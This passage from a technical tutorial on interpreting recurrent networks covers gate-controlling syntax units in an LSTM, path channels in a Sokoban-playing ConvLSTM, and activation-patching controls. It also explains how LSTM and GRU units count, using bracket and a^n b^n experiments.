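c_t = f_t·c_(t−1) + i_t·g_t
```

While unit 1150 is positive, it pushes the forget gate towards 1 and the input gate towards 0. The last line then reduces to c_t ≈ c_(t−1), so the number unit keeps its value. At the end of the dependency, unit 1150 turns negative, which pushes the forget gate towards 0 and the input gate towards 1. This gives c_t ≈ g_t, so the number unit can store the number of a new subject.

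A numerical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose unit 988 holds −1 after "boy", its candidate is 0 at "near" and "the" and +0.85 at "cars", and a_f and a_i are both zero:

| Push from unit 1150 (forget, input) | Forget gate | Input gate | Cell state after "cars" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +0.30 |
| +4, −4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | −0.93 |

Without the push, the attractor reverses the sign of the stored value. With it, the value barely changes.

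In a GRU, raising the update gate z both keeps the old value and blocks the candidate, so a single positive weight to z would be enough. The triggering neurons in Lee's GRU decoder are a good place to look for such connections.

Unit 1150 can't affect the number units' gates until one step after its own value changes, because the gates at each word receive the hidden states from the previous word. It therefore has to become active at "boy" to protect the stored number at "near". Because its activity builds up gradually, its effect on the gates may be weakest at that first step. This could be why the input gate closes late, whether or not the delay is useful for compound nouns.

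The number units also act on each other. Each has positive weights to the other's input and forget gates, and the weights from unit 776 to unit 988 are more than three standard deviations from the mean. After a plural subject, unit 776 is negative, so it pushes both gates of unit 988 towards zero. This clears what unit 988 has stored and keeps it from storing new input. Lakretz and colleagues describe the two units as mutually inhibiting, which should leave only one of them signalling a number to the output layer.

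### The missing test of the pathway

This account of unit 1150 is an inference from traces and weights. The ablation removed the syntax units as a group, along with all their effects on the rest of the network. Lakretz and colleagues did not intervene on just the connections from unit 1150 to the number units.

Unit 1150 may not control these gates by itself, because a gate depends on the sum of its inputs and the z-scores compare unit 1150 with the other inputs one at a time. If the other 649 recurrent inputs to a gate were independent draws from the same distribution, their total would typically be about 25 single-input standard deviations (√649) from its expected value, more than unit 1150's 11.2 at the forget gate of unit 988. This probably exaggerates their combined effect, since real inputs don't all reach their maximum at once, and many may stay constant between subject and verb. Only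 measuring the inputs' contributions at each time step would show whether unit 1150 controls the gates alone.

Lakretz and colleagues ablated units one at a time, including unit 1150, and report that no other unit had an effect comparable to that of 776 or 988. If those two units depended entirely on unit 1150, removing it should cause errors after both singular and plural subjects. Other units probably help maintain their gate values, at least in sentences this short.

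A direct test would set to zero the four weights from unit 1150 to the forget and input gates of units 776 and 988. If the account is right, the forget gates should fall and the input gates should rise at "cars", the stored number should fade or change, and errors should increase for both kinds of subject. Setting four other large weights into the same gates to zero would serve as a control.

The weight analysis also doesn't show how the process starts. In *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021) used an optimisation procedure to search the same LSTM for the fewest units that, when changed at the subject, would reverse the number of the verb. About five units were enough to reverse the model's choice in 88.8% of sentences. In one example, the procedure changed units 79, 93, 498 and 630 at "doctors", and most of them returned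 almost to their normal values after that word. De Cao and colleagues suggest that such units start the memory, while other units or cell states hold it.

By Lakretz's numbering, all four units are in the first layer, so they would reach the number units through the second layer's input weights, which the z-scores for recurrent weights don't cover. When De Cao's group changed values at every step instead, they found units 776 and 988 again, but not unit 1150. This isn't evidence against unit 1150, because a unit that only controls when to store a number has no value that means "singular" or "plural".

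Evidence from other languages doesn't fill this gap. Lakretz's group did not search for syntax units in the Italian network, but inferred from the model's success that similar ones must exist. In *Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models*, Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2025) found that removing unit 958 from a French LSTM harmed gender agreement over longer distances or across an attractor. They call it a syntax unit, and its cell states separated the genders less clearly than those of their gender units. But they did not trace its weights into the gender units' gates, so any role it has in controlling those gates is still a guess.

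### Planned moves in a Sokoban network

Researchers have tested connections more directly in an LSTM that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes across a grid onto target squares. The agent can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) investigates how the network plans its moves. Training rewarded the network for putting boxes on targets and solving levels, and penalized it for each step and for moving a box off a target, but never directly rewarded planning.

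The network is a convolutional LSTM, whose state is a grid with several channels. Each channel is in effect one unit copied to every square, with the same weights everywhere. Each copy receives input from its own square and the eight around it through 3×3 filters, so a single filter describes how one channel affects another across the whole board. The network has three layers of 32 channels and runs through them three times before each move. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that the network has 1.29 million parameters and that its output gate uses tanh. The gate's values therefore range from −1 to 1, so it can reverse a value's sign as well as scale it.

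Memory also works differently here than in units 776 and 988, because the plan persists mostly through the hidden state feeding back through the recurrent weights, not through a forget gate staying open. Taufeeque and colleagues tested each part of the LSTM by replacing it with its average at the first of the three passes. Performance fell by only 2.66% for the forget gate and 21.28% for the cell state, but the network could not solve any level when they replaced the input gate, the output gate, the candidate or the hidden state.

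To find the plan, they inspected all 96 channels and labelled them by what their activity predicted. Twenty channels mark the squares from which a box will later move in a particular direction, ten mark the same for the agent's moves, and 29 combine several directions. They call these 59 the path channels. Some cover roughly the next 10 moves, and others cover moves up to 50 steps ahead. To check that the channels don't just reflect the current board, they regressed each channel's activity on the positions of the agent, boxes, targets and floor, and every correlation was below 0.2. Adding future moves raised the correlation for box channels to 0.66.

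The filters between path channels extend a plan from square to square. If the "box right" channel is active at one square, its weights activate "right" at the next square. Other filters extend the path backwards from the target. Weaker ones connect different directions, so a path can turn when it can't continue straight. Negative input at targets and walls stops the path from extending further, and channels for competing directions suppress each other at the same square.

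One of these connections closely resembles the proposed role of unit 1150. Suppose one box will cross a square moving right, and another will later cross it moving down. A long-term channel holds the "down" move, while the short-term "right" channel pushes the input gate of the short-term "down" channel towards zero. Once the first box has moved, the "right" channel stops pushing, the gate opens and "down" enters the short-term channel. Taufeeque and colleagues traced this by averaging each channel's contribution to the gates at every time step. This kind of measurement is missing for the English circuit.

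They then tested the account with several interventions. In 10,000 recorded moves, they edited channels according to their labels to make the agent choose a different move. This worked 86.3% of the time with box channels and 53.2% with agent channels. The agent channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, but the test also included moves when it was. Edits based on earlier probes succeeded 82.5% of the time for boxes and 20.7% for the agent.

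Another test removed longer-term memory from selected channels. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the channels' state with what the network would compute from the previous image alone, starting from zero:

| Channels reset | Drop in levels solved |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 other channels | 10.5% |
| 37 random path channels | 41.3% |

The last row shows that the difference isn't simply due to the larger number of path channels.

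They also cut the connection between two channels. In a level with two equally good routes, the "down" and "right" channels normally compete until only one route remains. When they set the weights between these channels to zero, both routes stayed active. They demonstrated this on a single constructed level, but the pathway from unit 1150 needs the same kind of test.

The network backtracks when a planned path hits a wall. The channel becomes negative there, and the filters that extend plans also carry the negative value back along the path, erasing the plan. They tested this on a larger scale by searching 512 levels for squares where a plan's activity had fallen by more than half in one step next to a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the fall in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels, but only 48.9% for short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to other uses of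 negative values in short-term channels, such as competition between directions, but did not check this by excluding those cases.

Evidence from larger boards is less specific. Plans fade with distance, and the original network solves a zigzag level only up to 15×15. Modestly strengthening the weights from the hidden states raised the limit to 25×25, as one would expect if weak plan extension were the problem. But this changed all of those weights, and strengthening only the path channels' filters worked less well.

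Taufeeque and colleagues leave 21 channels unlabeled and can't explain what makes the network switch from one box to another. Moving the agent by a single square sometimes changes the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

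## Overwriting unit values to test a predicted role

Activation patching is a stricter test of a unit's role than ablation. Ablation can show that a network fails without the unit, but a network can fail for many reasons. In activation patching, a researcher runs the network on one sequence, saves the values of some units, and writes them into the same units while the network processes another sequence. If the units have the supposed role, the network should produce a particular output that it would not otherwise have produced, often at a particular step.

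Suppose some units count the steps until a decoder has to write a requested word. Zeroing them might make the word come early, late or never, but almost any damage to the network could have one of these effects. If we set the units back to their values from two steps earlier, the word should come exactly two steps late. Damage alone is unlikely to cause that exact delay.

Patching also lets the researcher choose what to change. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) illustrate this in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model completes with "Rome". Zeroing a component can worsen the answer if the component handles the language of the prompt, the landmark or the fact that the sentence is about a location. Inserting values from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark. Similarly, copying values from "the boys near the car" into "the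 boy near the car" changes only the subject's number. If the network needs a unit in every sentence but the unit carries no information about number, its value is the same in both phrases, so patching does not change it.

Fixing the sentiment neuron at +1 or −1 also overwrote a unit's value, but patching uses a value the unit had when the network processed another input.

### Setting up the test

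1. Write down the prediction, including which output should appear and at which step.
2. Choose a source sequence and a target sequence that differ only in the property the units are supposed to carry. The network should handle both correctly.
3. Run the source and save the candidate units' values.
4. Run the target and overwrite only the candidates, at the steps named in the prediction. The network computes everything else as usual.
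5. Count how often the predicted output appears, rather than how often the output changes.
6. Repeat the test with random groups of the same size from the same layer.

In an LSTM, step 4 usually means overwriting both c and h, so that the old value can't return from the cell state. In a GRU, overwriting h is enough.

The source should be an ordinary sequence. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares two ways of creating the contrast between runs, replacing a key word with a similar word and adding random noise to the key word's representation. In GPT-2 small, the two methods identified different attention heads as important for choosing the right name in a sentence. With noise, one head that normally helps with this task appeared to harm it. Zhang and Nanda found tentative evidence that the noise had pushed the model into states outside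 its normal range.

For a choice between two verb forms, the usual score is the share of the difference between the runs that the patch transfers:

```
effect = (L_patched − L_target) / (L_source − L_target)
```

L is the log ratio between the probabilities of the two verb forms. An effect of 0 means that nothing changed, and 1 means that the target run now behaves like the source run. A patch can produce an intermediate value just by damaging the network. For example, if L is +2 in the source run and −2 in the target run, a patch that leaves both verb forms equally probable brings L to 0 and scores 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this kind of false positive and recommend also looking at each answer's score separately.

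The direction of copying matters too, because copying a value into a failing run tests whether the unit is enough to restore the behaviour, while copying one into a successful run tests whether the behaviour needs the unit. Suppose a network succeeds if either of two units has the right value. Copying one right value into a failing run restores the behaviour, but copying one wrong value into a successful run does nothing, because the other unit is still right. If the network needs both units, copying one right value into a run where both are wrong does nothing, but copying one wrong value into a successful run breaks the behaviour.

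### Finding candidates in a GRU decoder

Lee and colleagues replaced unit values to test all four roles (storing, counting, triggering and outputting) in one GRU. They trained their encoder-decoder on pairs of consecutive lines from the Gutenberg dataset and from song lyrics on Lyrics Freak, taking each requested word at random from the second line. They appended the word and its position to the input without marking them as instructions, and gave the word no extra weight in the training loss. The model still put the word in the right place 98.5% of the time on one dataset and 98.1% on the other. An LSTM version reached 97.5%.

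They also replaced all the decoder's inputs with random words, and accuracy was still 98.0%. The decoder therefore can't be tracking its position from the words it has already generated, and must carry the count in its hidden state.

The search covered the 50 most common words and positions 1 to 13. It had three stages: a linear classifier, a filter and replacement.

The classifier was the support vector machine with recursive elimination described earlier, and its labels depended on the role. For storing units, it distinguished states in runs that would write a given word from states in other runs. For counting units, the label was the number of steps left before the word, so step 3 of a run with the word due at step 5 had the same label as step 4 of a run with the word due at step 6. For triggering units, it distinguished the state one step before the word from all earlier states. Outputting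 units needed no classifier because they were the units with the largest direct contributions (value times output weight) to the word's score. Lee and colleagues describe their 95% threshold in terms of training accuracy, which is weaker evidence than the same accuracy on new examples.

A classifier can rely on units that don't affect the decoder's output. The second stage therefore measured how much each candidate contributed to that output, using integrated gradients, a method from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017). A gradient measures how much the output would change if a unit's value changed slightly, so it can be zero even when the unit has made a large difference. For example, suppose an output rises from 0 to 1 as a unit goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. When the unit is at 2, the gradient is zero, even though setting the unit to 0 would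 lower the output from 1 to 0.

Integrated gradients solve this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline to the actual state:

```
IG_i = (x_i − x'_i) · ∫₀¹ [∂F(x' + α(x − x')) / ∂x_i] dα
```

Here x is the hidden state, x' is the baseline, and α moves from 0 to 1 along the line. F is the probability of writing the requested word at the requested position. In the example above, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output.

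The scores of all the units add up to F(x) − F(x'), which provides a check on the calculation. Software approximates the integral by averaging gradients at a limited number of points, so if the total is off, the average needs more points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of F(x) − F(x'), but they used 100 to 1,000 for an LSTM translation system. Lee and colleagues print the formula with only x_i inside F, but the scores are guaranteed to add up only if all the units move together along the line from x' to x.

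The choice of baseline affects which units pass the filter, and Lee and colleagues don't specify theirs. Zero is a common choice, but a unit that represents one of two options by staying at zero would then score zero for that option, because x_i − x'_i is zero. Using the average state as the baseline avoids this. With any baseline, a high score shows only that the output is sensitive to the unit, not whether the unit stores the word or releases it.

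### What the replacements did

The third stage was replacement. The table shows the results in percent:

| Units | Replacement | What the percentage counts | Lyrics Freak | Gutenberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storing | Zero, one step before the word is due | Word still in the right place | 10.7 | 20.0 |
| Storing | Their values from the previous step | Word still in the right place | 87.9 | 83.3 |
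| Counting | Their values from 1, 2 or 3 steps earlier | Word late by 1, 2 or 3 steps | 99.9, 99.9, 99.3 | 99.5, 99.3, 98.9 |
| Triggering | Their values from one step before the word is due, inserted 1, 2, 3 or 4 steps too soon | Word early by 1, 2, 3 or 4 steps | 99.8, 96.4, 91.2, 84.1 | 94.2, 93.0, 91.4, 90.4 |

The counting result is impressive because the word moved by the predicted number of steps even though about 80% of the layer kept its current values. The result covers only short counts, and a GRU unit's value stays between −1 and 1, which limits how far such a counter can go.

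The triggering test checks a bolder prediction, that copying the triggering units' values from step 5 into step 1 should make a word due at step 6 appear at step 2. On the Gutenberg data, the word came early in more than 90% of cases at every distance. This also supports the claim about storage, since the right word can appear at step 2 only if the decoder already holds it by then. On the lyrics, the success rate fell steadily with distance, and Lee and colleagues don't explain why.

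The direct evidence for storing units is weaker. Ablating them by setting them to zero lowers accuracy, but that could happen because they carry something other than the word that the decoder needs. Replacing their values with those from the previous step shows that they change little over time, but the same would be true of a unit that has the same value in every run. A better test, which Lee and colleagues don't report, would copy the storing units' values from a run where the requested word is "you" into a run where it is "i". If these units store the word, "you" should appear where "i" was due.

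For outputting units, they changed the state just before it entered the output layer. Zeroing these units, about 20% of the layer, reduced accuracy to nearly zero, while zeroing all the others left it at 99.9%. The first result is unsurprising, because the units were selected for contributing most to the word's score. The second shows that the decoder doesn't need the remaining units to keep the scores of competing words low at that step.

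### How triggering units change the gates

To write the word at the right step, the outputting units must change sharply at that step, so their update gates z must be low and their candidates far from zero. The candidates must also depend on the stored word, which requires high reset gates on the storing units. Lee and colleagues proposed that the triggering units cause both changes. Gates depend on the previous hidden state, which explains why the triggering units switch one step before the word appears.

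They tested this by masking the triggering units and recalculating the gates. For the word "i", the averages were:

| Gate | Intact | Triggering units masked |
|---|---|---|
| Update gate of outputting units | 0.067 | 0.410 |
| Reset gate of storing units | 0.860 | 0.594 |

Suppose an outputting unit is at 0 and its candidate is 0.95. Its new value is 0.89 with the triggering units intact, but 0.56 with them masked. Masking would also reduce the contribution of a storing unit with a value of 0.8 to the candidates' weighted sums from 0.69 to 0.48 (before multiplying by the weights), so the candidate would probably be weaker too.

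These figures also allow a rough estimate of how much of the gates' input comes from the triggering units. Lee and colleagues use simplified equations without inputs or constant terms, so a gate that receives nothing has a value of 0.5. Inverting the logistic function gives a total input of −2.63 for an update gate of 0.067 and −0.36 for a gate of 0.410. The triggering units would then supply about 86% of the input to the outputting units' update gates and, by the same calculation, about 79% of the input to the storing units' reset gates. Both percentages are approximate because the calculation treats average gate values as if they came from a single unit.

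In the reverse test, they masked everything except the triggering units, and the outputting units' update gates came close to zero, consistent with the earlier result. This evidence is more direct than the evidence that unit 1150 controls gates in the English LSTM, but the paper's main text gives gate values for only one word.

Anyone repeating this in PyTorch would need to adapt it, because PyTorch's GRU applies the reset gate at a different point. The outputting units' own reset gates would have to open instead.

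### Which groups would fail the test

Lee and colleagues don't report a comparison with random groups of units for any of the four roles. They refer to appendices for details, but the posted version doesn't include them. The comparison matters because their groups are large. Storing and triggering units each make up 15% to 25% of the layer, and counting units about 20%. In the transformer study by Kryvosheieva and colleagues, zeroing a random 5% of units did almost as much damage as zeroing 5% selected for grammar. Without a random comparison, we can't attribute the low accuracy after zeroing the storing units to their role.

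The timing results need a control, even though random damage wouldn't delay a word by exactly two steps. Overwriting the *whole* hidden state would cause that delay almost by definition. If every unit at step 4 takes its value from step 2, the decoder simply continues from step 2, and its inputs barely matter. A large enough group will therefore pass the counting test whichever units it contains, and the same is true of the triggering test. The results are evidence about particular units only if the chosen fifth of the layer passes and other fifths fail. A random fifth would contain about a fifth of the counting units, so it would probably do worse, but the paper doesn't report this comparison.

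Random groups should also match the candidates in how much the patch changes their values. Units whose values hardly differ between the source and target runs make a weak control, because overwriting them does almost nothing.

The number of random groups limits what the comparison can show. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns the comparison into a statistical test of whether a candidate beats a chosen share of random alternatives. To show at the 5% level that a group beats more than 90% of random groups, a test would need the group to beat at least 29 of them without a loss. Smaller comparisons can still expose a weak claim. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) compares edits to selected units with five random edits of the same size. In one setting, the model repeated itself no more often with four of the five random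 edits than with the selected edit. In another, the selected edit beat all five.

Even a perfect result against random groups can mislead. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested 12 selected units in a small transformer that answered questions about capital cities. Zeroing them reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, while zeroing random units had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 units' values with their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect. The units took nearly the same values whatever the question, so zeroing them removed a constant that the model relied on. There was no evidence that they carried information about a particular city. The storing units in the GRU need this second control, although they are unlikely to be purely constant, because the classifier had to use them to tell words apart.

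*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses both kinds of control when patching attention heads. One control patches an equal number of random heads, and the other patches the selected heads with values from a prompt that has the same rule but different words. The patch counts as evidence for the proposed mechanism only if its effect is larger than that of both controls. An equivalent test for storing units would include values from a run with the same requested word, which should change nothing, and values from runs with several different requested words, each of which should make the network produce the word requested in that run.

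In a second experiment, Yavuz overwrote the values of 12 units while models answered two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* whose answer is "Scar" and whose intermediate step is "Simba". Values from a question about the intermediate step made the answer begin with that step in 26 of 32 cases across three models, while overwriting random units never had this effect. Values from an unrelated question also reduced the preference for the original answer, by a median of 85% to 92%. The loss of "Scar" is therefore weak evidence about what the units carry, much weaker than the appearance of "Simba".

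The full group of 12 was often larger than necessary. In one model, four of the units were enough to change the answer to the *Lion King* question. Much smaller groups might also be enough in Lee's decoder, which could be tested by removing units from each group until the predicted shift disappears.

### Overlapping and changing roles

Each word has its own storing, counting, triggering and outputting units. If each of 50 words uses about 20% of the layer for storage, the average unit belongs to around ten storing groups. Calling one of these units "the unit that stores *i*" would be misleading, because the word's identity depends on the pattern across the group. The counting units are also specific to a word, which is odd because one countdown could serve every word. Lee and colleagues say that groups can overlap but don't report how many counting units different words share.

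Overlap between roles is a bigger problem for the triggering result. The classifier looked for units that distinguish the step just before the word from earlier steps. A counting unit also distinguishes that step, because it reaches its extreme value at about that time. If the triggering group contains many counting units, copying its late values to an earlier step would also move the countdown forward, and the word would come early even if there were no separate triggering units.

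Timing could separate the counting and triggering roles. In the proposed mechanism, counting units act on triggering units one step later, and triggering units act on the gates one step after that. Patching only the triggering units at step 1 should therefore produce the word at step 2. Patching only the counting units, with values from the same late step, should switch the triggering units at step 2 and produce the word at step 3. The test would exclude every unit that belongs to both groups. Storing and outputting are easier to tell apart when the same unit does both, because storing ends one step before outputting begins.

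### States the network would never reach

A patched state combines values from two runs, and the combination may never occur naturally. Suppose that the natural values of two units fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both in the circle, but combining the first value of (1, 0) with the second value of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside it. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that for most shapes, swapping single coordinates will eventually produce states outside the natural set. The exception is a box whose sides line up with the units' axes, because each unit's range is then independent of the other units' values.

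Moving a state outside its natural range can be harmless. If the later weights are insensitive to the difference, the network behaves as it would from a natural state. But Grant and colleagues also constructed a small network in which a patch changed the decision as predicted for the wrong reason. The patch shifted a state by the average difference between two classes. In one of the two cases, its entire effect passed through a unit that was inactive for every natural input, so the network never used this route on its own. In an extended version of the network, the same patch could lead to a third class when another input changed, which a test in only one context would have missed.

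They recommend reporting how far patched states are from natural ones and testing the patch in several contexts. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, automates the first check. It measures each patched state's distance from the average state in standard deviations, adjusted for correlations between units, and flags distances above 2. That cutoff is too low for a whole recurrent layer. In a layer of 650 units with roughly bell-shaped values, a typical natural state is about 25 (√650) from the average. A better cutoff would be a distance that nearly all held-out natural states fall below.

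The counting and triggering patches in Lee's decoder probably differ in this respect. Setting the counting units back by two steps resembles a naturally occurring run in which the same word is due two positions later. One could check this by taking the counting values from the same step of such a run instead of from earlier in the current run. Patching in either set of values should have the same effect.

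The triggering patch creates a more unusual state because it switches on the triggering units while the counting units still indicate that several steps remain. This conflict is greater the earlier the patch is applied, which may be why success on the lyrics fell from 99.8% to 84.1%. If so, the high success rates at short distances better reflect what these units normally do. One could test this explanation by measuring how far each patched state lies from natural ones and comparing successful patches with failed ones. Where several units share the information, a patch may instead need to replace a learned combination of them.

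## Finding units that count

Lee and colleagues tested the counting units in their GRU decoder on positions up to 13. A GRU's units stay between −1 and 1, which still lets it count that far but makes counting to several hundred much harder. An LSTM's cell state isn't confined to that range, and in a small LSTM one unit can hold a count that a person can read off a plot. Identifying which units count is harder, because many signals rise steadily while a network reads and a plot alone doesn't show which of them are counts.

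### How an LSTM unit counts

The usual test language consists of n a's followed by n b's, such as "aaabbb". To tell these strings from ones like "aaabb", a network has to keep track of how many a's still lack a b. Weiss and colleagues showed that one LSTM unit can do this if its gates sit at the ends of their range. The cell update is c_t = f_t·c_(t−1) + i_t·g_t, and four settings of it are useful:

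| Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | New cell state | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +1 | c + 1 | Count up |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | c − 1 | Count down |
| 1 | 0 | Any | c | Ignore a symbol |
| 0 | 0 | Any | 0 | Reset |

With the first setting for a and the second for b, the string "aaabbb" gives:

| Symbol | a | a | a | b | b | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| tanh(c) | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.995 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0 |

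The last row shows the hidden state h when the output gate is fully open. Raising the count from 0 to 1 changes h by 0.76, but raising it from 2 to 3 changes h by only 0.03. At counts of about 10 or more, h rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. A plot of h therefore looks like a switch, and the count is visible only in c.

The rest of the network receives only h, which distinguishes zero from a positive count but not 12 from 13. That is enough for this language, which only requires detecting whether the count has returned to zero. Weiss and colleagues point out that comparing two counters is unreliable for the same reason.

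Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, built such a network by hand. It has three units, and weights of 127 push its gates so far that they equal 0 or 1 for all practical purposes. It was correct for every n up to 1,500, and the construction works for any n. (In 32-bit arithmetic the count would stick at about 16.8 million, where adding 1 no longer changes the number.)

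This network also shows how a search of h values can miss a perfect counter. The counting unit's output gate opens only at b's. On "aaabbb", its h is 0, 0, 0, 0.96, 0.76, 0, so the unit looks inactive during the a's even though its cell state climbs to 3.

### Why a GRU unit can't do the same

A GRU unit's update can be rewritten as a change from its old value:

```
h_t − h_(t−1) = (1 − z_t)·(n_t − h_(t−1))
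```

The size of each step depends on the unit's current value. Suppose z is 0.9 and the candidate n is +1 for an a and −1 for a b. On "aaabbb" the unit then takes the values 0.10, 0.19, 0.27, 0.14, 0.03 and −0.07. The upward steps shrink as the value rises, the downward steps are larger, and the unit ends below zero although the string is balanced. The mismatch gets much worse with longer strings. After 20 a's the unit is at 0.88, and six b's bring it back to zero. Seven b's take it below zero no matter how many a's come first.

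A trained GRU can compensate by changing z and n as the count grows, but this requires precise intermediate values, whereas an LSTM only has to push its gates to their limits. Even with equal steps, a unit counting to 1,000 between −1 and 1 can move by at most 0.002 at a time. Finite precision limits the number of distinct values in that range, so beyond some length different counts must share a value.

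Weiss and colleagues mention that one way to avoid the unequal steps is to divide the unit's value by a constant at every symbol. But a GRU unit can't reverse this by multiplying, so counting down would need a second unit. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* describes a similar one-way signal, in which fading magnitudes encode list positions.

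*A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures* (2020) finds the same difference in idealised networks whose gates and squashing functions output only their limiting values. Such a GRU has a fixed amount of memory no matter how long the input is, while an LSTM can use its cell states as counters. According to *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021), the LSTM's memory grows with the logarithm of the input length. A counter that changes by at most one per step can have 2n + 1 values after n steps, so storing it takes about 11 bits for n = 1,000.

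Short counts like those in Lee's decoder are still possible. If its counting units go from −0.9 to 0.9 in 13 steps, each step is about 0.14, which is easy to distinguish. The units also move in only one direction, so they don't need matching upward and downward steps. Weiss and colleagues expected this kind of result, arguing that a GRU can learn to count up to some limit seen in training but won't generalise far beyond it. The limit depends on the coupling of the old value and the candidate, so an LSTM variant that ties its input gate to 1 − f can't count without bound either.

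### Counters in small trained networks

Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM and a GRU, each with one layer of ten units, on strings with n up to 100. The LSTM was correct up to n = 256. After that, it rejected balanced strings and accepted strings with one extra b. The GRU accepted strings with one extra b once n passed 38, well within its training range, and strings with two extra b's once n passed 97.

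They also tested both networks on 1,000 strings with n between 0 and 200, adding or removing up to two a's and up to two b's. The LSTM scored 100% and the GRU 87.0%. If all the changes were equally likely, only a fifth of the strings were balanced, so rejecting every string would score 80%, only 7 points below the GRU.

The training data may explain why such an imprecise count was enough for the GRU. In its unbalanced training strings, the numbers of a's and b's were drawn independently, so they rarely differed by just one.

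The plots agree with the scores. On 1,000 a's followed by 1,000 b's, the LSTM gave the wrong answer, but its cell states still obviously rose and fell. A second LSTM, trained on n a's, n b's and n c's, had two clear counting units, as the task requires. In the GRU trained on a's and b's, a few units might have been counting over a limited range, but no unit had a clear counting trace.

These strings change direction only once. Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, used brackets, where a count can go up and down any number of times. In their hardest counting task, six types of bracket appear in one sequence and each type has to balance separately, regardless of the others. The networks trained on sequences of up to 50 symbols and then read sequences of 52 to 100. A sequence counted as correct only if every prediction along it was right. The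 table shows the median of ten runs:

| Task | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|
| One bracket type | 100% | 84.4% |
| Two types, each balanced separately | 99.4% | 93.1% |
| Six types, each balanced separately | 98.1% | 85.1% |
| Two types, properly nested | 0.2% | 0.05% |

In an eight-unit LSTM trained on the six-type task, six cell states each followed the number of open brackets of one type. The evidence is from plots, without ablation, but it is stronger than a similar plot for a's and b's, because the other five bracket types keep arriving while a unit's own type is absent, so a unit that only tracked the passage of time would not match the count. Some units in these networks counted sequence length instead.

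The last row of the table shows what counting can't do. The sequences "([])" and "([)]" contain the same brackets, so their final counts are the same, but only the first is properly nested. To tell them apart, a network must remember the order in which the brackets opened, and none of the networks learned to do this.

Suzgun and colleagues also trained a single-unit LSTM on one bracket type, and it learned the task. That unit must hold the count, because the network has no others.

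### How a count drifts

The LSTM in Weiss's experiment failed beyond n = 256 because its steps up and down were not exactly equal. Weiss and colleagues illustrate this with a unit that goes up by 0.99 for each a and down by 0.98 for each b. After 100 a's and 100 b's, the cell state is 99 − 98 = 1, which indicates one unmatched a. This matches the observed error, a preference for one extra b. The real drift must have been smaller: if the network failed once the excess reached half a count, it was gaining about 0.002 per pair.

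A forget gate slightly below 1 causes a different kind of drift, because it removes a fixed share of the count at every step. With steps of exactly +1 and −1, the leftover after n a's and n b's is −(1 − f^n)²/(1 − f). The table compares the two:

| Imperfection | Leftover after 100 pairs | Leftover after 200 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Steps of +0.99 and −0.98 | +1.0 | +2.0 |
| Forget gate of 0.9999 | −1.0 | −3.9 |
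| Forget gate of 0.999 | −9.1 | −32.9 |

If a unit counts up and down in unequal steps, its error doubles when the string doubles in length. A leaking forget gate makes the count reach zero too early, and this error roughly quadruples with each doubling at first. Even a forget gate value of 0.999 makes a count of 100 too inaccurate to use.

Later work on longer sequences repeatedly found this early zero. In *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022) trained ten single-unit LSTMs and ten single-unit GRUs on one bracket type, again with sequences of up to 50 symbols. All ten LSTMs were at least 99.8% accurate on sequences of 52 to 100 symbols. On sequences of 1,000 symbols, neither type got any sequence completely right. On average, the first error came at symbol 917 for the LSTMs and symbol 473 for the GRUs.

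In another test, the networks read 500 opening brackets followed by 500 closing ones. Most LSTMs failed shortly before the end, as expected if the forget gate leaks. The GRUs failed soon after the first closing bracket, which fits the oversized downward steps in the GRU example above. Both types did better when the same number of brackets came in shorter runs, which kept the count small. El-Naggar and colleagues looked briefly at the gates and found saturation in only a few of the networks.

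The same group worked out what exact counting requires in the simplest possible case. El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2023), in *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences*, considered a single linear unit that multiplies its old value by a weight u, then adds p for an opening bracket or q for a closing one. The unit has to be at zero whenever the brackets balance, and at no other time:

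```
"()"                  q + u·p = 0
"(())" and "()()"     q + u·q + u²·p + u³·p  =  q + u·p + u²·q + u³·p
                      which simplifies to  (q − p) = u·(q − p)
```

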